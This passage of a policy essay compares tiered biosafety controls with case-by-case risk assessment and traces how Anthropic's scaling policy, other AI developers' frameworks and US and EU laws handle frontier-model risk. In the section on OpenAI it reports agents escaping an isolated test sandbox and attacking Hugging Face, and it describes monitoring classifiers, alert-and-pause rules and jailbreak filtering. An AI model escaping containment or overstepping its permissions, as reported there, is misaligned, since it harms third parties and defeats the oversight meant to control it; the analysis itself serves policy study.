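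Comparing accident rates would be hard even for a well-funded team. Laboratory infections are uncommon, many laboratories have little reason to report them, and the fourth edition came out during a pandemic that changed workloads everywhere. NIH's draft would help a little by requiring institutions to publish their incident reports and NIH to publish a yearly summary. It also provides for a national centre to analyse incidents and near-misses, with some protection from enforcement for institutions that report voluntarily. But calculating a rate also requires knowing how many people did how much work, and incident reports alone do not include that information.

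The evidence behind individual controls is also thin. *The Biosafety Research Road Map*, a project of WHO, the World Organisation for Animal Health and the think tank Chatham House, started from signs that biosafety policies do not always rest on clear evidence. Unnecessary measures cost money and distract staff, and unsound ones can give a false sense of security. This is a fair argument against the standard packages, but it also counts against tailoring, because a laboratory that chooses its own controls must choose from the same poorly tested measures, usually with less expertise than the people who wrote the package.

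### What an assessment demands, and whether assessors agree

Risk assessment takes people, information and time. Under NIH's draft, a biosafety committee needs at least five members with suitable expertise, two of them from outside the institution. It can approve a project for no more than three years and must review any change that might affect the risk. One of ABSA International's respondents warned against committees on which administrators with no laboratory experience approve applications with little scrutiny. Another wanted a public database of agents and their risks, like Canada's, so that institutions would not each have to collect the same facts. ABSA International itself opposed requiring safety officers to have advanced degrees or credentials, because many people cannot obtain or afford the credentials until mid-career.

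*National Biosafety Management System* (Orelle, Nikiema and colleagues, 2021) attributes weak biosafety in low- and middle-income countries to fragmented programmes, limited money and expertise, expensive equipment and a lack of political will. *Strengthening Biorisk Management Capacities in Burkina Faso* describes a review that found no adequate national guidelines in the country. Experts wrote a first national guide, sent it to all public healthcare facilities, and drafted a regulation on how to assess risk. A country at that stage can benefit from the flexibility of WHO's method only after it has trained people to use it.

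Even trained assessors can disagree, though the clearest figures come from farms rather than laboratories. In *Semi-Quantitative Biosecurity Assessment Framework*, assessors scored how well a dairy herd was protected against a strain of salmonella. The researchers measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when assessors agree perfectly and near 0 when their scores have little to do with what they are rating. With minimal instructions it was below 0.50, which the researchers considered poor, and assessors saw biosecurity differently whatever their education or experience. With a written scoring guide it rose to 0.60, but that result came from only six assessors and one herd, with a margin of error from 0.37 to 0.83. It hints that assessors agree more when someone has settled part of the answer in advance.

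Fixed categories do not guarantee agreement either. Using ABSA International's database, Bickell notes in the blog post *Behind the Biohazard Sign* that some countries put the anthrax bacterium in risk group 2 and others in group 3. Some of that difference may be sensible, since WHO wanted countries to classify for local conditions. One of the most-liked comments in the American survey, with nine likes, was that institutions handling agents from the same risk group interpret laboratory safety in "wildly" different ways.

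Risk matrices can also rank risks in the wrong order, because they turn ranges into single words. Suppose a laboratory calls an exposure "possible" if its yearly chance is between 1 and 10 per cent, and a consequence "severe" if it means more than 30 days of illness. A procedure with a 9 per cent chance of a 28-day illness is possible and moderate, which is medium risk on WHO's matrix. A procedure with a 2 per cent chance of a 35-day illness is possible and severe, which is high risk. Yet the first causes an average of 2.5 days of illness a year and the second 0.7. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that such reversals are a general weakness of the method, and that users can give the same risk opposite ratings because the categories need interpretation.

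WHO's answer, that professional judgement has to stay in the process, addresses the arithmetic but not the disagreement between assessors. Some supporters of procedure-based assessment want more structure instead. *An 8-step procedure-specific risk framework enables reproducible biosafety level assignment* attributes both excessive and inadequate containment to rigid links between risk groups and biosafety levels, and proposes a set sequence of steps that ends in a biosafety level. In effect, it keeps the tiers and standardises how assessors choose them. Only a trial with many assessors and many procedures could establish whether laboratories would agree more often in daily use.

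The University of Illinois tells its laboratories that underestimating a risk makes harm more likely, and that unnecessary safeguards may lead staff to circumvent the required ones.

### What carries over to other technologies

Anyone who plans to replace tiers in another field should first find out who else relies on them. WHO dropped the tier numbers from its manual, but laws, buildings and reporting duties still used them, and WHO itself went back to them in its COVID-19 guidance. Publishing individual decisions, as NIH proposes to do, looks like an easy way to make later assessments faster and more consistent. Before changing the rules, it would also help to start counting accidents and the amount of work done. Biosafety did not do this, so nobody can now say which approach is safer.

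Laboratories are a poor guide to AI in other respects. WHO's reform was meant above all for the many laboratories with little money, whereas only a few companies build frontier AI models, and they can afford skilled assessors. Staff shortages are therefore a weaker objection to case-by-case assessment in AI than in biosafety. But having so few developers makes it harder to learn from experience, because a national agency can compare thousands of similar laboratory experiments, while each new frontier model has few precedents. If a technician catches the microbe she works with, the laboratory has a reason to revise its assessment, and usually only a few people are harmed. An AI developer, by contrast, may never learn that someone has misused its model, and it cannot get the weights back if a thief copies them.

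## How did Anthropic's policy move from listed controls to arguments?

Anthropic has issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, appears to be the latest. Anthropic first listed the safeguards that a dangerous model would need, then specified the outcome those safeguards must achieve, and later began asking for a written argument that the risk is contained. Most of this happened in two rewrites, in October 2024 and February 2026. The February rewrite also changed what Anthropic promises to do if its safeguards are not good enough. A company could make that change without moving to written arguments, or the reverse, and the reasons for one are not reasons for the other.

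### Version 1.0: model classes and detailed rules

Version 1.0 assigned each model to a class with its own set of controls. An ASL-3 model needed the ASL-3 controls, which were specific technical and operational measures. Version 1.0 also fixed the rules for testing, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Staff had to use evaluations settled in advance, repeat them every three months, and devote 1 per cent of compute to elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform at its best in a test. They also had to keep a sixfold buffer so that the tests would give warning well before a scaled-up model became dangerous.

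According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

Anthropic's 2023 policy automatically required stricter safeguards for any model able to copy itself and keep itself running without human help. A year later, Anthropic concluded that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not call for ASL-3, and it turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing. It conceded that it had chosen the threshold partly as a placeholder while it worked out what the threats were. In the same revision, it added a threshold for models that can significantly speed up AI research.

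Anthropic also reviewed how well it had kept to version 1.0 and reported four lapses:

- Its latest evaluations finished three days after the three-month deadline.
- It had replaced the tasks named in the policy for testing autonomy, although an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring it to amend the policy first.
- Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step.
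- Tests in one domain could not establish the sixfold buffer.

The company judged that none of these lapses created more than minimal risk, which is plausible, at least for the test that was three days late. But an outsider who has the dates can establish that the test was late without knowing anything about AI. Anthropic responded partly by loosening the rules. It extended the interval to six months, because the shorter one had pushed teams to test often instead of testing well, and it dropped the required buffer, because nobody could yet predict it with confidence. Both changes are reasonable, but they leave outsiders with fewer lapses that they could detect.

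### Versions 2.0 to 2.2: outcomes replace lists

From October 2024, Anthropic used "ASL" only for groups of safeguards. Capability thresholds now determined when a model needed them, so Anthropic could apply stricter safeguards because of one ability without reclassifying the whole model.

At this point the policy began to use arguments to judge whether a model had reached a threshold. Instead of running tests fixed in advance, Anthropic had to make an "affirmative case" that the model was far enough from each threshold, an idea it borrowed from safety cases. Anthropic's reasons were that predefined tests can miss new dangers or raise the alarm too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the Board to approve them beforehand.

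The safeguards became, in Anthropic's words, "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused". The company now set overall standards for security and deployment, with requirements for meeting them. It also let the safeguards vary with the users. A system open to the public had to pass intensive red-teaming, in which hired experts attack it to find weaknesses. Access controls combined with monitoring were enough for internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted customers.

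Anthropic still listed specific controls. On the day version 2.0 took effect, it published a long description of the ASL-3 safeguards it was planning. The four planned layers against misuse were access controls, classifiers (smaller AI models that screen requests and answers as they pass), slower and more thorough monitoring afterwards, and rapid repair when someone finds a jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's restrictions. The security plans included approval by more than one person for any access to the weights, decoy weights to expose intruders, and sweeps of offices for surveillance devices. The description is about as concrete as the BSL-3 list, but Anthropic labelled it "non-binding", so the company could drop any item without breaching the policy.

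Version 2.1, in March 2025, loosened the idea of levels. Anthropic withdrew its promise to define the tests for each level before it built models of the level below, because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model's abilities in biology and in running research projects, for example, may not become worrying at the same time. The company said instead that it would reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. As a result, the criteria for the next level no longer had to exist before anyone needed them. Version 2.2, two months later, changed only a footnote about which insiders ASL-3 security had to stop.

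### Version 3.0: a strong argument at each threshold

The February 2026 rewrite is built around a table of four capability thresholds, which cover known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, AI systems in a position to commit serious sabotage, and the automation of research. For each threshold, the table lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and what it recommends for the whole industry. Nearly every industry recommendation is that a frontier developer "should make a strong argument" that some specified harm will not become significantly more likely.

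The policy still names concrete controls, but as examples of what such an argument "will likely require". For novel weapons, Anthropic expects the argument to require security roughly equal to SL4 on RAND's scale, one level below SL5, which RAND thought nobody could yet meet.

The strong argument is a recommendation, so Anthropic does not promise to have one before it deploys a model. It does promise to publish Risk Reports every three to six months that discuss whether it has crossed the thresholds and whether it believes it is meeting the matching standard.

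Anthropic still uses ASLs to describe its current safeguards, but says it dropped specific lists of controls for future models because it found them "overly rigid". It could not say in advance which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold, or which measures would then be enough.

The history above partly supports this. Test methods went out of date, and a trigger set in 2023 turned out to be wrong. But the thresholds in the new table have needed revision too. In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote the threshold for novel weapons. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) had described help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" that could cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The current wording describes a model that could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit, and the damage need only be comparable to that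 of COVID-19. Anthropic also revised the threshold for automated research twice in five months.

This evidence concerns triggers and tests, though, and version 3.0 kept its triggers. The evidence against lists of controls is thinner. Anthropic never wrote a detailed list for ASL-4, so nobody has found one too rigid in practice. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and put both into use, and its announcement of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes ASL-3 as a success that was feasible at reasonable cost. By the time the company activated ASL-3, in May 2025, it was a set of outcome standards. The record therefore supports requiring outcomes, but gives little evidence about whether a list for stronger models would have failed. "Overly rigid" is best read as a forecast, and a sensible one, because tests for this technology go out of date within a year.

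Anthropic also acknowledges that leaving developers free to argue for safety in their own way "creates a challenge", because one party's idea of good risk assessment and mitigation "may be very different from another's". Such a difference soon appeared when the nonprofit evaluator METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic would prefer that third parties, ideally under national regulation, decide which arguments are adequate. It hopes the recommendations will grow more specific with time, which would restore some of the detail it removed.

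### One requirement in three versions

Protection against misuse for biological weapons appears throughout the policy's history. The table's quoted phrases for versions 1.0 and 2.0 come from Anthropic's descriptions of them in its changelog, and those for 3.4 come from the policy itself.

| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 2.0 (October 2024) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The model reaches the ASL-3 class, judged by "prespecified evaluations" | The model reaches a capability threshold, or Anthropic cannot make an "affirmative case" that it is far enough away | The model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use such weapons |
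| Safeguards | "Specific operational and technical safeguards" | An overall deployment standard; public systems must pass "intensive red-teaming" | Anthropic will "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections; the industry should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe |
| If the safeguards fall short | Pause development and deployment | Do not train or deploy | No promise to delay on this ground alone; Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" |

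The trigger became more exact between the first column and the last, since an outsider can picture an undergraduate science degree more easily than a model class. The scope shrank a little, from plans in 2024 that also covered radiological and nuclear weapons to a 2026 table that lists only chemical and biological ones. The description of the safeguards became looser, and the consequence of failure became much weaker.

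Anthropic's promise to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections is the nearest thing to a fixed tier left in its policy. The protections include classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers" (Anthropic's first filters for weapons content), access controls for trusted users who are exempt from the filters, bug bounties (rewards for people who report weaknesses) and a number of security controls. "Specifics may change," Anthropic says, but the measures will stay equally robust or get stronger, so past performance sets the minimum. An evaluator with enough access could test the promise about classifiers by attacking the old and new filters in the same way and comparing the results. The promise about security would be much harder to test, because Anthropic describes those controls only as "noteworthy".

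The floor may not be firmly binding, because a footnote describes the whole column as a summary of commitments made elsewhere, not a source of new ones. The closest rule in the body of the policy is weaker than the column. Under it, Anthropic will keep its practices in line with what a Risk Report describes, "or track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", and should make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. Read strictly, this rule lets the company lower a safeguard as long as it reports the change.

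Most of the requirements that remain firmly fixed are procedural. Anthropic must publish the reports on schedule, share unredacted copies with at least 200 employees, keep a channel for staff to report breaches, and commission a yearly outside check on whether it followed its own procedures. Deadlines, head counts and signatures, which version 1.0 applied to safeguards, now apply to documents. Anthropic can revise any of these requirements. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the Board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic's independent oversight body.

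### The promise to hold back

Until 2026, Anthropic changed the form of its safeguards but not the consequence of failing to meet them. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which came seven months after the detailed lists of controls were dropped, still opened with a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would keep the risk below acceptable levels. The commitment therefore did not depend on the lists, and Anthropic could have kept it in version 3.0 by promising not to deploy a model until it had made the strong argument.

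Tailored controls are compatible with a firm duty to stop. Under WHO's reform, a laboratory that cannot afford the controls its assessment calls for is still not supposed to do the work.

Anthropic dropped the promise for a different reason, which it calls a collective action problem. The risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one pauses while others press on with weak protections, the least careful set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. The company added that "this situation has not yet arisen", but it thought it likely enough to prepare for. In support, it said in its announcement that US federal safety legislation had made little headway, and that the safeguards it had sketched for the highest levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It had also expected that crossing a threshold would persuade others to act.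 Instead its biology tests produced a "zone of ambiguity", in which a model did too well for anyone to call the risk low, but the tests were too crude to show that it was high.

An appendix of commitments that depend on competitors replaces the old promise. Two of these commitments can require Anthropic to delay, but only for "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as those past the threshold for automated AI research.

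| Situation | What Anthropic promises in version 3.4 |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety | To delay until it matches their protections |
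| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | Nothing about delay |
| The model could help make novel biological weapons but has not crossed the research threshold | Nothing about delay |

The last two rows follow from the gaps between the others. The final one matters most for the biological example, because a model could pass both weapons thresholds without triggering either delay commitment. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a share-offering document of 10 November in which Anthropic says it has met the research threshold, based on the models it expects to build.

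The appendix also puts the burden of proof on the case for delay. Anthropic must delay only if it has "clear" or "strong" evidence about its competitors, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies, so it may go ahead when in doubt. The collective action argument does not require this. A company worried about reckless rivals could instead have promised to delay unless it had clear evidence that one of them was about to overtake it, which would have made delay the default in doubtful cases.

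### Criticisms and defences

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces and discusses a list of complaints that the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin put to Anthropic in autumn 2026. One was that version 3.0 "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. This is nearly right, but the policy keeps a narrow unilateral promise to delay when Anthropic is clearly ahead. The complaint is unrelated to the move from listed controls to arguments, and a return to detailed ASL-4 controls would not answer it unless Anthropic also restored the duty to stop.

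Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with examples of restraint that had required sacrifice, including delaying its Mythos model and filtering biology questions very aggressively. Mowshowitz agreed that the sacrifices were substantial, although he thought other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them. He concluded that the company's approach could be enough if the problems of AI safety are within the range of what it is doing, but that the outlook is grim if they go well beyond it. The examples are good evidence of what Anthropic's present leaders are willing to do, but weaker evidence on Calvin's point, since a commitment is meant to hold even when leaders are no longer willing.

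A better defence is that the old promise constrained Anthropic less than it appeared to. From version 2.0 on, Anthropic itself judged whether its safeguards were adequate, so it could always have kept the promise by judging generously. The company says it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance was easy, but preferred to admit the difficulty openly, which is to its credit. This also shows how the two changes affect each other, because the vaguer a requirement is, the less a promise to stop constrains the company. Someone who wants the promise back should therefore also want a standard definite enough for an outsider to notice when the company has missed it.

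In the same announcement, Anthropic says one of the policy's successes was pushing the company to build better classifiers, because ASL-3 required them. This counts against its decision, since Version 3.0 removes the rule that made such safeguards a condition of launch. Version 3.0 replaces that rule with a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which the company calls ambitious but not "hard commitments". Anthropic will grade its own progress toward them.

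In February 2026 Anthropic set a non-binding goal of building, by January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological filters that would match the combined findings of its bug-bounty participants. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it finished in October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run between April and September. Non-binding goals can evidently get work done. But Anthropic chose this one with "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, and it judged in its own report whether it had. Missing the goal would have caused Anthropic some embarrassment but would not have delayed any model.

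Anthropic still says that it might stop, and version 3.1, in April 2026, made explicit that it may pause in any circumstances it thinks fit. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls halting AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", yet writes that the company would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. He also describes voluntary steps that he hopes to formalise over time. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The company will also wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. In his post, Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic set its own at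 14 days.

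## What do other developers and the law fix in advance, and what do they leave to judgement?

Anthropic's policy binds only Anthropic, and its Board can drop it. GovAI counted 11 companies that had followed Anthropic in adopting similar frameworks by early 2026. Several governments now require such frameworks, and GovAI describes the companies' documents as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

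The laws require a company to write a framework, disclose it and follow it, but leave most of the content to the company. None of them prescribes a package of safeguards the way the BSL-3 list prescribes doors and airflow. The closest to an exception is the EU's code of practice, which lists security measures but lets a company substitute equivalent ones.

### Three company frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the company's policy on severe risks, defines High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Before release, a High model needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A Critical model needs them during development too, and OpenAI is supposed to halt further development if it has not yet specified safeguards that would be good enough. OpenAI still used these thresholds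 in September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

OpenAI has therefore fixed the trigger and the consequence but not the safeguards, for which it gives only examples. A staff Safety Advisory Group judges whether a given set of safeguards is enough and advises the company's leaders, who decide. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post from the time, objected that the sections on safeguards generally don't state a level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". That seems right about the safeguards, and the lack of a stated level weakens the promise to halt, as vague standards did in Anthropic's earlier policy.

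Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, whose third version dates from September 2025, sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. For theft of the weights, it matches each threshold to a security level on RAND's scale, from SL2 for help with biological weapons up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. For misuse, by contrast, the developers write a safety case, which a corporate governance body must find adequate before general release. The third version extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that pass the thresholds for AI research. Google DeepMind presents the measures as recommendations for the whole industry because, it says, they protect society only if other developers do something similar. Anthropic gave much the same reason for rewriting its own policy five months later.

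xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, does something different in kind. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 sets numerical limits for the system it is about to deploy, with the safeguards switched on. The system must answer fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted questions, such as requests for help with biological weapons. For the risk of losing control of a model, it must give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a public test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure.

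An outsider with the test questions and access to the system could check these limits in an afternoon, which nobody could do with a safety case. The second limit also shows how a fixed standard can go wrong, because xAI chose something it could measure that is only loosely connected to the danger. A model that lies 49 per cent of the time passes, and even a perfect honesty score would be weak evidence of whether the model could escape supervision.

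### What OpenAI changed after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a supposedly isolated cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI responded by stopping frontier models in its research clusters from doing any work that could execute code or reach the internet. The company then opened a narrower route for running code and assessed each workload before letting it resume. It also isolated untrusted code more strongly, tightened network limits and cut back standing access rights.

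The most precise of the new rules concerns monitoring. It covers all reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, and OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the training or evaluation. Monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost.

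This control and its trigger are both fixed. The trigger is unusually practical, because comparing a new model with a known one is easier than deciding whether the new one has some abstract ability. The default in doubtful cases is to stop the activity, which is the reverse of the default in Anthropic's commitments to delay.

OpenAI also moved towards written arguments. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new Preparedness Framework was coming. On 28 September the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company admits that it cannot yet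 make such arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unforeseen complexity. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acted against its developers' intentions.

OpenAI's practice is new mainly in its timing. Google DeepMind asks for a safety case before release or wide internal use, but the July attack came out of OpenAI's own testing, so a check at release would have been too late. The content of the practice is less settled, because OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify it.

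By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. It describes three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment), with a safety review before a model can advance to the next. Reviewers ask whether the combined protections are enough for the model's capabilities and access. OpenAI now holds that developers should train frontier models without live internet access, so that control no longer depends on the reviewers' judgement. It tests the barriers by having its own strongest models attack them. The post is less firm about who checks the reviewers. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review their determinations, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

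### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its fuller duties apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, choose safeguards, protect model weights and govern internal use. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the law does not set the thresholds or specify what a developer must do when a model crosses one, so a company can comply by following a weak framework.

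New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have gone further than California's law by setting a required outcome, though a vague one: developers could not deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed that ban and brought the text close to California's, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* groups Illinois' SB 315 with the California and New York acts as a transparency measure, and Anthropic supported all three.

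The EU fixes more in advance. Its AI Act places binding duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers can show that they meet those duties by following the safety and security chapter of the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. A company that signs the chapter writes its own framework, defines its own risk tiers and criteria for accepting a risk, and sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model before placing it on the market. It must assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

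The chapter also has an appendix of security measures, such as encrypting the weights and keeping a register of every device that holds a copy. A signatory that does not follow one of these measures must adopt another that achieves the same objective. The appendix is closer to a biosafety list than anything in American law, but it covers theft and tampering, and it leaves the company to decide how to protect against misuse.

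Even a duty fixed by law can depend on how someone interprets a word. The AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident of May 2026, and suggests that uncertainty about the duty's scope may be part of the reason.

| | Trigger for stronger safeguards | Fixed in advance | Left to assessment | Who accepts the assessment |
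|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) and later changes | High or Critical capability in one of three areas | Safeguards before release at High and during development at Critical; no live internet in frontier training | Which safeguards, and whether they are enough | OpenAI's leaders, on staff advice, with oversight by a board committee |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | Critical Capability Levels | A recommended RAND security level for each threshold | Safeguards against misuse, argued in a safety case | A corporate governance body |
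| xAI, Risk Management Framework (2025) | Deployment of the system | Maximum failure rates on named tests | How to get below them | xAI |
| EU code, safety and security chapter | Risk tiers that the company defines | Four risks to assess, a report before release, and listed security measures or equivalents | The tiers, the acceptable risk, and protection against misuse | The company first; the European Commission can demand changes or order a model off the market |
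| California's SB 53, with close relatives in New York and Illinois | Thresholds that the company defines | Topics the framework must cover, publication and incident reports | The thresholds, the safeguards and the acceptable risk | The company; the state can penalise it for breaking its own framework |

### Lists survive in security

The controls and security levels that developers and governments fix in advance mostly concern theft and containment. Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels, the EU code lists controls in an appendix, and OpenAI's new rules cover networks, isolation and alerts. For misuse, nearly everyone relies on a judgement that the safeguards are good enough.

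The likely reason is that security engineers had decades of practice before anyone trained a frontier model. Thieves steal model weights much as they steal any other large file, so encryption and access limits are as sensible for one model as for another. Filters against dangerous questions are newer, and a fixed list of them can go out of date when someone publishes a new jailbreak. A company can therefore fix the controls that engineers already understand and judge the rest case by case. Even well-understood controls can fail, though. OpenAI had relied on a sandbox, which is a standard control, and the agents got out of it in the July attack.

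### Two documents, one of them binding

Laws that enforce a company's own promises give it a reason to promise less, at least in the document the law covers. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices align with California's law and the EU code. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic likewise has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy.

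Another of Nathan Calvin's complaints, in the list Mowshowitz reproduced, was that this compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployments. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. That defence has some merit, because a company fined for every missed ambition would publish fewer ambitions. But it also concedes the critics' point that no court will enforce the stricter document. Mowshowitz writes more broadly, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that he does not know how to specify a risk report that a company would find hard to game.

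A law could narrow the gap by setting minimum requirements for the framework's content, or by letting someone outside the company reject it. The proposals before Congress in late 2026 include both approaches.

### Proposals before Congress

The most detailed bill is the US House of Representatives' bipartisan *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July. It grew out of a June discussion draft whose safety provisions borrowed heavily from recently enacted frontier AI laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Like those laws, it would require large developers to write, publish and follow a framework. It would add a yearly audit of their compliance and give a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

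The bill has tiers, but they sort companies instead of models. A developer enters the "large" tier with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, and the "very large" tier at $5 billion and $10 billion respectively. Each tier includes the duties of the one below, as biosafety levels do. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, writes that obligations would depend on what a system can do, but in the bill's text they depend on computing power and money, which are easy to check but poor measures of danger.

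Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government, to judge whether their safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is a very open standard. Most of the detail is about the assessor. An applicant for a licence would have to submit its benchmarks and methods and explain how they will keep pace with the technology. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the methods became obsolete, or if a model that the organisation verified fell short, unless it had identified the fault and the developer failed to correct it. The bill thus addresses outdated tests, the problem that defeated Anthropic's early rules, by regulating whoever chooses the tests. In June, Lori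 Trahan's office (2026) defended the idea by arguing that private verifiers are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator".

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary would have to justify the order if the developer challenged it. The bill would also stop states from adding duties on transparency, auditing and incident reports for catastrophic risk.

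By December the bill looked unlikely to pass in this form, as Democrats had won both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might proceed without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict, and would add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft with a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. A duty of care is an old legal form of case-by-case assessment, since compliance depends on whether the company took reasonable care in the circumstances.

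In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that transparency was no longer enough. On 30 November, Amodei published his own outline, with five principles for legislation, three of which strengthen assessment. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*, companies would have to assess risks before training or internal deployment. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and regulators could block training or release if they found the risk unacceptable. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees.

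The other two would fix something in advance. One is the 60-to-90-day wait before a significantly more capable model may help to improve its successors. A regulator could extend the wait, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It is easy to check whether a developer has waited long enough, but someone must still decide which models are significantly more capable.

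Under the last principle, a developer could not train or deploy a model that crosses a specified capability threshold unless its safety and security had improved to match. This would make the if-then commitment that Anthropic gave up in February a legal requirement for all developers. The principle is consistent with Anthropic's reason for dropping the commitment, since a rule that binds all competitors removes the collective action problem. The outline fixes the trigger and the consequence but leaves open whether the matching standard would be a list, an outcome or an argument. Whoever writes that standard will face the difficulties that Anthropic cited when it stopped writing lists.

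Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders as a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI. No safeguard would make such a system lawful, so nobody would have to judge whether its safeguards were adequate. A regulator would still have to decide which systems count as superintelligent.

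## How did each approach behave when a threshold came into play?

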